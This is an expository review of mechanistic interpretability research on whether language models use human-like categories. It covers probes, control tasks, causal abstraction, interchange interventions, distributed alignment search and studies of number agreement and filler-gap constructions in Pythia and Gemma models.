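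This procedure reduces the search bias but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to choose which outcome to measure. Yao and colleagues measured the preference for the right verb form because they already had the concept of agreement. Pierucci and colleagues reply that the outcome can be unfamiliar. One could measure, for instance, whether the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a", but hardly anyone would think to do so. Comparing all the next-word probabilities before and after a change would avoid the choice, but it would show only that the change had some effect.

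A researcher also cannot approach a model without any theory. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions in activation space and that only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder could miss a distinction that the model stores in some other way as easily as a probe for plurals would.

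Another weakness of the test of failed interpretation is that it treats people's failure to understand something as evidence. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a representation with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning. No experiment could rule that out, so the label "xeno" would always be provisional. They also leave "adequate" undefined, and it isn't always clear what they would count. Their first example is a representation that makes distant tokens more likely to share a feature of spelling. They say people could describe this completely, in which case it seems to belong in $H$. All their examples are hypothetical, and they report no xeno-representation in an actual model.

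### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues support their proposal with an argument from set theory. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all states that the activations at some point in a network could take. They define a property as any subset of $\mathcal{Z}$, namely the states that have it. The set of all properties is then the power set $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. One can list all such strings one after another, so the set $\mathcal{D}$ of properties that have a description is at most as large as the set of whole numbers. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, Cantor's theorem makes its power set larger than that:

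$$|\mathcal{D}| \le |\mathbb{N}| < |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

Some properties therefore have no finite description.

The mathematics is correct, but it shows very little about language models. The same argument applies to a thermometer. If temperature is continuous, there are more sets of temperatures than descriptions, but nobody concludes that thermometers use distinctions humans can't understand. The argument shows only that indescribable properties are possible. Pierucci and colleagues say that most subsets of $\mathcal{Z}$ are irrelevant to the model and that experiments are needed to find which ones it uses.

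Their strings also include mathematics, computer code and diagrams encoded as symbols. The gap is therefore between everything that anyone could ever write down and everything else, rather than between human concepts and machine concepts. A trained model can be written down because it is a file of finite length. Given that file, "the states in which this neuron is positive" fully specifies a property. If a model uses a distinction, its code and weights are a finite description of how it does so. An experimental procedure is also a finite text, so researchers could never pick out a property that lies outside $\mathcal{D}$. The argument thus concerns properties that no model computes and that the proposed search couldn't find.

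For real computers, which store numbers with finite precision, Pierucci and colleagues replace the argument with one about the length of descriptions. A network with $N$ possible states has $2^N$ properties. Any property can be described by listing the states that have it, but the list may be impossibly long. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 states and therefore $2^{1024}$ properties. There are fewer than $2^{1000}$ strings shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one property in 16 million has a description that short. For almost all the properties, no description is much shorter than a record of whether each state has the property.

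This holds for an arbitrary property, but training doesn't pick properties arbitrarily. A neuron in Pythia-1B's feed-forward layers receives its input through 2,048 weights. At 16 bits each, they take up four kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a list of states but still far more than a person can take in. We can't determine by counting whether a sentence or two could replace those weights without losing much; we have to study trained models.

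### New words for machine concepts

People can have a concept without having a single word for it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue where English has only "blue", but English speakers can make the same distinction by saying "light blue" or "dark blue". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) want people and models to share new words for concepts that only one of them has. They assume without argument that people and machines divide up the world differently. A model's notion of sentiment probably differs from ours, even if a neuron responds to most of the same sentences, and calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to overlook the difference. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it means.

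They tested the idea on Gemma 2B. They added one new token $w$ to its vocabulary, put the token into ordinary English prompts, and trained only the token's vector $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt containing the new word, $y_c$ is a response that fits the intended meaning, $y_r$ is a response that doesn't, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that falls as the model favours $y_c$ more. Every other weight stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

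In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Hewitt and colleagues took 700 instructions and had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, revise its responses until they were the right length. The revised responses served as $y_c$ and Gemini's first attempts as $y_r$. When they tested the unmodified Gemma with ordinary English, it met neither this limit nor one of 400 to 600 words on any of their test instructions. With the new word, many more responses did. In one example, Gemma's recipe for tiramisu was 344 words too short before and within the limit afterwards. (The longer recipe lists ladyfingers among its ingredients and never uses them, so the word conveyed length but not quality.)

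In the second experiment, on variety, Hewitt and colleagues showed Gemini up to four earlier responses to an instruction and asked for a different one. They trained the new word to make Gemma more likely to produce the latest response than the one before it. To test the word, they asked Gemma for a whole number between 1 and 9, treated one number as correct, and calculated the chance of guessing it within $n$ tries. Random guessing gives $1-(8/9)^n$, which is 69 per cent for 10 guesses and over 99 per cent for 40. The unmodified Gemma chose 5 and 7 so often that its average chance was only about 20 per cent after 100 guesses. The new word made the guesses much more varied and greatly increased the chance of a correct one.

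Both experiments taught a human concept to a model. They show that one trained vector can control a model's behaviour where an English phrase fails, but they don't reveal a concept that people lacked. Only a third experiment started from the model's own judgements. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and scored them from 1 to 5, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to make Gemma favour its highest-scoring response over its lowest. When they then asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one for "good" and refused for "not good", and refusals were often the responses it scored lowest.

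This is a real but modest finding about Gemma's standards, and it can be reported in one sentence of ordinary English. The experiment also started from a human category, since Gemma was told to rate how good each response was. Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words. They object that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, as English would be without the word "house". This is a good argument for new words, but a weaker one than their title suggests.

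### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero is a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Earlier studies had found correlates of human concepts such as king safety inside chess engines, but Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that human players didn't have. As Hewitt and colleagues recount, they developed one process for discovering such concepts and another for teaching them. They succeeded in teaching them to four grandmasters, each of whom has won a world championship title. (Kim is an author of both papers.)

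Schut and colleagues showed that a machine can have a useful concept that no person has yet, and that experts can learn it. But they specifically looked for concepts that were both new and teachable, so we can't infer from their success how many of AlphaZero's concepts are impossible to teach. They also chose pupils who were already close to understanding the concepts, and less accomplished players might have learned nothing.

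AlphaZero differs from a language model in two ways that matter here. It learned from its own games, whereas a language model learns from what people have written, so we would expect AlphaZero to have more concepts that are new to people. Chess also provides a clear test of whether a concept is useful, because a player who grasps it should choose better moves. There is no equally clear test for a concept that a language model uses to choose its next word.

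### Could some concepts be impossible to translate?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi end *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* by conjecturing that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no "alien concepts" that are vital to their behaviour. An unfamiliar machine concept counts as alien only if people still can't understand it after effort, translation or a good explanation. In the conjecture's strong form, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important in the behaviour of such a system, given enough time, memory aids and other tools. In the weak form, people can understand most of it.

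Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the result that any universal computer can simulate any other. But simulating a system is different from understanding it, since a person with enough paper could do every multiplication in a language model and reproduce its output without understanding the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the conjecture is true, and they leave it to others to define which systems it covers. They argue only that it matters, because interpretability research could hardly proceed if most of a model's concepts were incomprehensible.

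The conjecture is compatible with much of what Pierucci and colleagues say. A model might use many distinctions that people have no concept for yet, and people might be able to learn nearly all of them. In that case $X$ would be large today and shrink as research went on. The AlphaZero study is a small example of such learning, and nobody has yet shown that a language model contains a distinction that people can't learn.

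### No short explanation in any vocabulary

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, warn that even if people could understand each part of a model, the whole explanation might be too long to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so a paragraph explaining the model, at less than a kilobyte, would be a billion times smaller. They argue that if such a summary existed, engineers might have been able to build a much simpler model in the first place. They compare the model to a driver who can't say why he chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences went into the choice.

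They also point to earlier studies whose findings did not fully generalize. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs one specific task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In a study of the language model BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron showed a clear pattern, which disappeared when the researchers switched to another dataset.

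Futrell and Mahowald can reply that a real pattern such as "subject" only has to predict some of the model's choices, not summarise the whole model. A short explanation implies that a smaller model is possible only if the explanation is complete enough to replace the original. For example, knowing that Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects wouldn't help anyone build a smaller Pythia.

This reply doesn't answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions. They think that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that a compressed explanation loses those cases. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, which failed when an adverb was added, fits their description. A rule that is right 99 per cent of the time can be good enough for a linguist, but someone who wants to know whether a model is safe may care most about the remaining 1 per cent.

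Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend looking inside models, but through representation engineering. This method treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic units and changes them, for example to make a model more honest. In practice, this leads back to human categories, because someone has to choose "honesty" before looking for the corresponding pattern.

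## How can a human category be tested against a model's computation?

Researchers who choose a category such as "honesty" or "subject" before looking inside a model still have to find out whether the model uses it. They first trained probes to read such categories from activations. Later they erased a category and checked what the model could no longer do. In the stricter test that is now usual, they swap the category's value between two inputs and check whether the output changes as a simple causal model predicts.

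### Reading a tree from activations

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to read a sentence's whole dependency tree from a model. The tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", "keys" is one link from "vanished", while "cabinet" is two or three links away, depending on the annotation scheme, even though it is right next to "vanished" in the sentence.

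The probe is a single matrix $B$. It multiplies the difference between two words' activation vectors, $h_i$ and $h_j$, and the squared length of the result should equal their distance in the tree:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training on sentences annotated by linguists adjusts $B$ and leaves the model unchanged. On new sentences, Hewitt and Manning joined the words with the smallest predicted distances between them. For BERT, a model from 2018, this recovered a little over 80 per cent of the annotated links. A baseline whose contextual layers had random weights recovered about 60 per cent.

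So BERT's activations contain much of the tree in a simple geometric form. But $B$ was trained on annotated trees, and even the random network did fairly well, so the score partly reflects what the probe learned.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

The worry was general. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the probe's own contribution. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "cabinet" might always count as category 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. They then computed

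$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer both identified parts of speech from ELMo, a recurrent language model, with about 97 per cent accuracy. On the arbitrary labels, the linear probe reached about 71 per cent and the deeper one about 93. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore about 26 points for the linear probe and less than 5 for the deeper one. The deeper probe could have memorised most of its answers, so its 97 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo.

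Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's activations. They trained a linear classifier for the property and deleted the direction it relied on, replacing each activation $h$ with $h-(w^{\top}h)\,w$, where $w$ is that direction scaled to length one. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than guessing, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

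This was real progress, but removal is a crude test. It leaves behind any information stored in a nonlinear form, and it shows only that predictions get worse. The hypothesis that a model uses the subject's number to choose a verb should let us predict which verb it will choose after a given change. Probes are still an easy way to find candidates, but Mueller and colleagues say that the typical measure for testing a specific hypothesis is the accuracy of interchange interventions.

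### What it takes for a causal model to fit a network

An interchange intervention tests for causal abstraction. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The researcher can intervene on the model by fixing a variable at a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on it. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables.

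Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the relation between the two as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ is the simple causal model. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the simple model's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the simple model.

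*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation doesn't specify where in the network a variable is. Constructive abstraction, a stricter notion, does so by assigning each variable a block of the network that no other variable shares.

### A worked example

A causal model of subject-verb agreement can have one variable, $N$, between the sentence and the verb. $N$ is the grammatical number of the subject. The verb is "are" if $N$ is plural and "is" if $N$ is singular.

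The test uses a base sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and a source sentence, such as "The author near the windows". In the causal model, $N$ is plural for the base and singular for the source. Replacing the base's value of $N$ with the source's changes the predicted verb from "are" to "is".

The researcher then does the same in the network by copying the part of the activations that she thinks holds $N$ from the source run into the base run. If "is" is now more probable than "are", the network has done what the causal model predicts.

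The swapped part has to be small for this test to mean much. If she replaced everything the network had computed from the base sentence, she would in effect be giving it the source sentence, and the verb would change whatever mechanism the network used.

The score is called interchange intervention accuracy. It is the share of pairs on which network and causal model agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y_{\text{network}}^{(k)} = y_{\text{causal model}}^{(k)}\right]$$

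Suppose, as an invented example, that she tests 100 pairs. In 50 of them, the two subjects are both singular or both plural, so the verb should stay the same, and it does in 49. In the other 50, one subject is singular and the other is plural, so the verb should change, and it does in 38. The verb is as expected in 87 of the 100 pairs, so the score is 87 per cent.

The overall score makes the result look better than it is. A swap with no effect would still score 50 per cent, provided the network gets the original verbs right, because it would pass every pair with matching subjects. On pairs with different subjects, where the swap should have an effect, it worked 76 per cent of the time. Readers need to know the mix of pairs to interpret the overall score.

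### Distributed alignment search

The example assumed that the researcher knew which part of the activations to swap. Often no set of neurons works, although that is the obvious choice. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a task from research on animal and child cognition. The network receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. The natural algorithm has one variable for each pair. Researchers found no sets of neurons in the trained network that behaved like these variables, but they did find matches after rotating the activation space.

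An invented case with two neurons shows why rotation helps. Let $n$ be $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and let $a$ be $+1$ for a living thing and $-1$ for an object. Suppose the first neuron holds $n+a$ and the second $n-a$. "Keys" then gives $(0, 2)$ and "author" gives $(0,-2)$. Copying the first neuron from "author" to "keys" changes nothing, because both values are 0. Copying the second changes number and animacy together. But number alone lies along the diagonal, the direction $w = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and we can swap just that:

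$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(w^{\top}h_{\text{source}} - w^{\top}h_{\text{base}}\big)\,w$$

The result is $(-2, 0)$, which stands for a singular object.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer, a position and a number of dimensions to swap. The method starts with an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it, pair by pair, to make the verb predicted by the causal model more probable after the swap:

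$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\log p\left(y_{\text{causal model}}^{(k)} \mid \text{base}^{(k)},\ \text{swap from source}^{(k)}\right)$$

The network's weights stay fixed, and the researcher computes the final score on pairs not used in the search. The rotation is an example of an alignment map.

This solves the problem of overlapping neurons but brings back a problem with probes. The search tunes thousands of numbers to make the hypothesis succeed, so a high score may come partly from the map, just as a probe's accuracy may come partly from the probe itself.

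### With a free enough map, everything fits

A rotation is a rather limited map. The definition of causal abstraction itself doesn't require this limit, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens without it. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
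- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers to begin with.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions mild. They show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

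A free map can make a swap succeed even if the network has no mechanism for number. Each sentence produces a distinct activation, so the map can encode it as a value for $N$ and a label for the exact sentence. A swap then produces a combination that no real sentence has, such as "singular" with the label of "The keys to the cabinet". The map works as a lookup table because it can send this combination to any activation that makes the network output "is".

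The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one, using reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations scored much worse in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, which would suggest that the variables become hard to find there. The difference vanished with the reversible networks, which are more powerful maps than rotations. These maps also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

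They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, while those with 31 and 70 million don't. With a powerful enough map, the algorithm fitted models of all four sizes perfectly before any training. In the largest model, which starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, a powerful map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

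These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that already perform the task. A test that an untrained network passes can't show whether training gave a model the concept of a subject.

Training did not find a good map for every algorithm, though. One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first object and does everything else in one step. The theorem covers this algorithm too, but no map that Sutter and colleagues trained for it got much beyond 50 per cent. They suspect that the reversible network was too small.

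### Limiting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The proof doesn't work if only rotations are allowed, and in the experiment with names, rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, which is how a good test should behave. Sutter and colleagues say they share the intuition that the maps should be simple but can't justify it formally.

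Restricting the analysis to rotations is safe only if models store the relevant variables along straight directions, and some networks don't. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the length of a vector, so the same symbol at several positions lies along one line. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, but an analyst who uses only rotations would have trouble finding one.

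Even a linear map can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the gender of the subject appears to control the number of the verb, a claim linguists would reject. An English model has an extra neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as it would without it. A linear map can still pick out a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number. Copying the value along that halfway direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man changes both the neuron and the verb-number direction. The change in the neuron has no effect, but the other change makes the verb plural.

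The same thing seems possible in real models without adding a neuron. Sutter and colleagues searched Pythia-1B for the absurd rule, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. They found a direction along which copying values from sentences with female subjects raised the odds of a plural verb, including in test sentences not used in the search. They prove that such a link exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough, another steers the output, and the gap between the groups is large enough compared with the spread within them. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions. One member of the team, Kyle Mahowald, defends linguistic categories as real patterns in work with Futrell.

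Nobody would propose the gender rule, so it does little harm. The second case is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, does the same, then copying "no carry" from "18 and 11" should change its answer from 91 to 81. Pure rotations couldn't produce this change, but the slightly more flexible map could. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions the map had found. The model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, which is strong evidence that it hardly relies on them for adding. It isn't proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

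A swap shows that a direction is sufficient to control the output. Deleting the direction, as in amnesic probing, tests whether the model needs it. Sutter and colleagues also moved a sentence to each point of the two-dimensional plane and plotted the model's output. For ordinary number agreement, singular sentences already lie where the model produces singular verbs, and plural ones where it produces plural verbs. For gender and carrying, the sentences separate along one diagonal while the output changes along the other. Anyone who finds a promising direction can make this plot.

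Researchers could also use linguistics to decide which maps to allow. Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose allowing only subspaces consistent with a descriptive rule. They use Turkish, where an "n" takes on the place of articulation of a following "g", so "sen" plus "ge" is pronounced "seŋge". If a model represents this rule, switching off the corresponding feature should give "senge". The prediction is specific, but so far they offer no results. Their limit would rule out many arbitrary maps, but it would also prevent researchers from finding distinctions that linguists haven't described, which Pierucci and colleagues want to look for.

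### Testing on new data

Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, accept the 2025 theorem. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if any map makes the two agree, and even a contrived map gives real control over the network. They think it would be hard to ask for more if the goal is only to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network.

But researchers see only a small sample of what a model does and want to know what it will do with other inputs, or after more training. The task is usually vague too, since nobody can list every sentence that counts as a case of agreement. A good explanation therefore has to predict what the model will do, which requires attention to how the network implements the algorithm. If the map relies on structures unrelated to how the network works, it will probably fail on new inputs.

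There is some evidence for this. When Sutter and colleagues repeated their 2025 experiment with different names in training and testing, the powerful map scored poorly, as a lookup table would with no entries for the new names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would handle variants of a task. In one such task, the model must say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

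In the agreement example, researchers could learn the direction on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject is also the first noun, and test it on "Behind the cabinet, the keys". Copying the direction from the second sentence should produce a plural verb if it carries the subject's number and a singular verb if it carries the first noun's number.

Testing on new data doesn't catch every mistake, though. The parasitic link between gender and number worked on held-out sentences, presumably because both directions are real and only the connection between them is false. Pythia's ordinary behaviour exposes the gender rule, since the model doesn't tend to write "the woman are". The carrying rule gives the right sums, so ordinary behaviour can't expose it, and only the deletion and the plot gave reason to doubt it. A researcher would do well to run all these checks and repeat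 them on an untrained network.

Other models provide another kind of new data for testing a claim. "Head 7 in layer 13" identifies a component only within Pythia-1B, so researchers have to decide which parts of the claim should hold in other models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from several random starting points. These heads emerged at about the same stage of training, around step 1,000, but their location varied much more. Similarly, a claim about agreement might hold across models for what a component does and when it develops, but not for where it is.

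### When a model gets the category wrong

Passing these tests may not be enough to say that a model *represents* the subject's number. Geiger and colleagues list three requirements: the structure must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the structure must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes address the first requirement and interventions the second.

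The third is about mistakes. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A researcher who has found the direction for $N$ can copy its value from this sentence into "The author near the window". If the verb there becomes plural, the model had stored the wrong number for "key". If it stays singular, the model had stored the right number and the mistake arose elsewhere. Here the category "subject number" helps explain an error, which researchers could not learn from a list of correct predictions.

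However, an algorithm that included the mistake as an exception would fit the network better than the simple agreement rule does. Strictly speaking, the network implements that messier algorithm, and under it the output is correct. We can call the output an error only if we prefer a simpler description that fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler descriptions may also predict better, which is close to Dennett's reason for calling beliefs real.

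### Simple features take up more room

All these tests start with a candidate category, and the usual ways of finding one favour some categories over others. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features at once, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly and generalised to new inputs. Yet just before the output, the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5 per cent. Most of the neurons that carried information about the hard feature still responded more to the easy one.

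Two causes explain most of the gap. One is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned earlier take up more of the activations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The other is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several different ways and spread it over more dimensions. They report similar biases in transformers, and also toward features that are merely more common in the data.

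Many standard methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. Comparisons between networks were also misleading. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look much like each other.

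The strength of a human category's signal therefore doesn't show how much the category matters compared with others. Singular and plural might well be easy in this sense. A relation such as c-command, which depends on the structure of a whole sentence, could be just as important to a model's predictions and barely visible in its activations. An interchange intervention tests a direction by its effect on the output, so a faint feature can pass. But a researcher has to look for that feature first, and one who only tests the largest patterns in the activations may never do so.

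## Which grammatical categories have been found at work inside transformers?

Much of the early evidence for grammatical categories inside neural networks concerns number. In 2019, Lakretz et al. reported "number and syntax units" in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, cites early work on recurrent networks as evidence that single neurons can capture grammatical links between distant words. Also in 2019, Clark et al. and Voita et al. each described attention heads that follow syntactic relations.

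Attention patterns alone can't show whether a head affects the output, yet most studies of syntax only observe the model. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that 19 per cent used interventions.

Some of the most detailed causal evidence for number agreement comes from a circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses but failed on sentences with an added adverb, even though adverbs don't affect agreement in English. It therefore covers more than one sentence pattern but not the full grammatical rule.

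### Seven constructions with a gap

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the subject. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions contain a dependency between a filler and a gap, and many theories of grammar treat this dependency as the same in all of them. A model could instead learn each construction separately.

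Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this on seven constructions: two kinds of embedded question ("I know who…" and "I wonder who…"), direct questions, relative clauses, clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"), pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was…") and topicalisation ("Actually, the boy the man liked"). Each sentence had a partner without a filler. For example, "I know who the man liked" was paired with "I know that the man liked". The first can end after the verb, so the model should predict a full stop, while the second still needs an object, such as "him".

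They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the residual stream that controls this choice. If they copied the value along that direction from the sentence with "who" into the one with "that", the model should predict a full stop. They learned each direction from all but one of the constructions and then tried it on the one they had left out. Their score, called ODDS, is the change in the log odds of the two endings:

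$$\text{ODDS}=\log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{source ending})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{base ending})}-\log\frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{source ending})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{base ending})}$$

The source sentence supplies the value and the base sentence receives it. With natural logarithms, a score of 9 means the swap made the source ending about 8,000 times more likely relative to the base ending.

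The test set for Pythia-1.4B had 400 sentences for each construction. Half the templates had a person as the filler and half had a thing ("what the man built"), a difference linguists call animacy. The table gives the scores derived from Boguraev and colleagues' regression, using the best layer at each position.

| Position of the swap | Construction used in the search, same animacy | New construction, same animacy | Construction used in the search, other animacy | New construction, other animacy |
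|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Article ("the") | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Noun ("man") | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Verb ("liked") | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

At the verb, where the model predicts the ending, a new construction did almost as well as the ones used in the search, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This result would be expected if the model treated the seven constructions alike. At every position, transfer was also significantly stronger than in two control tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, and the other compared verbs such as "ran" and "liked", which lead to the same endings without any filler.

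Animacy is harder to reconcile with the linguist's category, because the usual accounts of English filler-gap dependencies give it no role. Yet switching between people and things reduced the effect at the verb by over four points, far more than switching constructions did. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people are more likely to repeat a sentence structure if some of the words are repeated too. Part of the reduction may have a simpler explanation. In four of the seven constructions, changing the animacy also changes the competing ending from "him" to "it", so a direction that partly suppresses "him" would work less well on sentences about things.

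The constructions also differed in how well their directions worked on other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 direct questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalisations in 16,622 English sentences from the web. Directions learned from common constructions tended to transfer to others, though only weakly, and rare constructions tended to benefit from directions learned from others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that training data contains too few examples of each rare construction for a model to develop a separate mechanism, so the model reuses one from a similar, common construction.

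Relative clauses and topicalisation don't fit this pattern. Relative clauses are the most common construction but transferred poorly to the others, and topicalisation is rare but received little transfer. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. That is plausible, and similar constructions did generally transfer better to each other, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results and could check it on only seven constructions.

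A harder test used longer sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", where the filler "who" belongs to a verb in a later clause. Grammarians regard this as the same dependency over a greater distance. Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked as far as "nurse", before there is any sign of a second clause. They became much weaker at "said" and recovered by "liked". The learned directions may therefore encode something like "this clause will have a gap", which is narrower than "a filler has not yet been matched to its gap".

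### Three attention heads

A swap in the residual stream shows that some information is present at a position, but not which part of the network put it there. Two constructions could use different heads and still produce similar vectors. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) therefore also tested individual heads and feed-forward layers, replacing the output of one at a time with its output for the partner sentence. This method requires no learned direction.

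Kumon and Yanaka used the same seven constructions, but drew the words from a list of 4,275 and varied the fillers and endings. In Pythia-1B, the same three of the 128 attention heads stood out across the constructions, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from zero). Feed-forward layers process the filler early on, the heads carry the information to the verb, and later feed-forward layers turn it into a prediction. The pattern was different when the model had to name the country for a capital city over a similar distance. They found comparable shared mechanisms in Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and in two Gemma 3 models, and saw the same trend in a small set of natural sentences.

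They then tested whether the result held for new data, with a different vocabulary and a second template for each construction. Replacing whole outputs gave consistent results on old and new sentences. Distributed alignment search did not, because directions that worked on familiar templates failed on new ones. This casts doubt on the scores in the table above, because Boguraev and colleagues drew their training and test sentences from the same templates. But their main conclusion holds up better than their method, because replacing whole outputs, which involves no training, also revealed a mechanism shared by the seven constructions.

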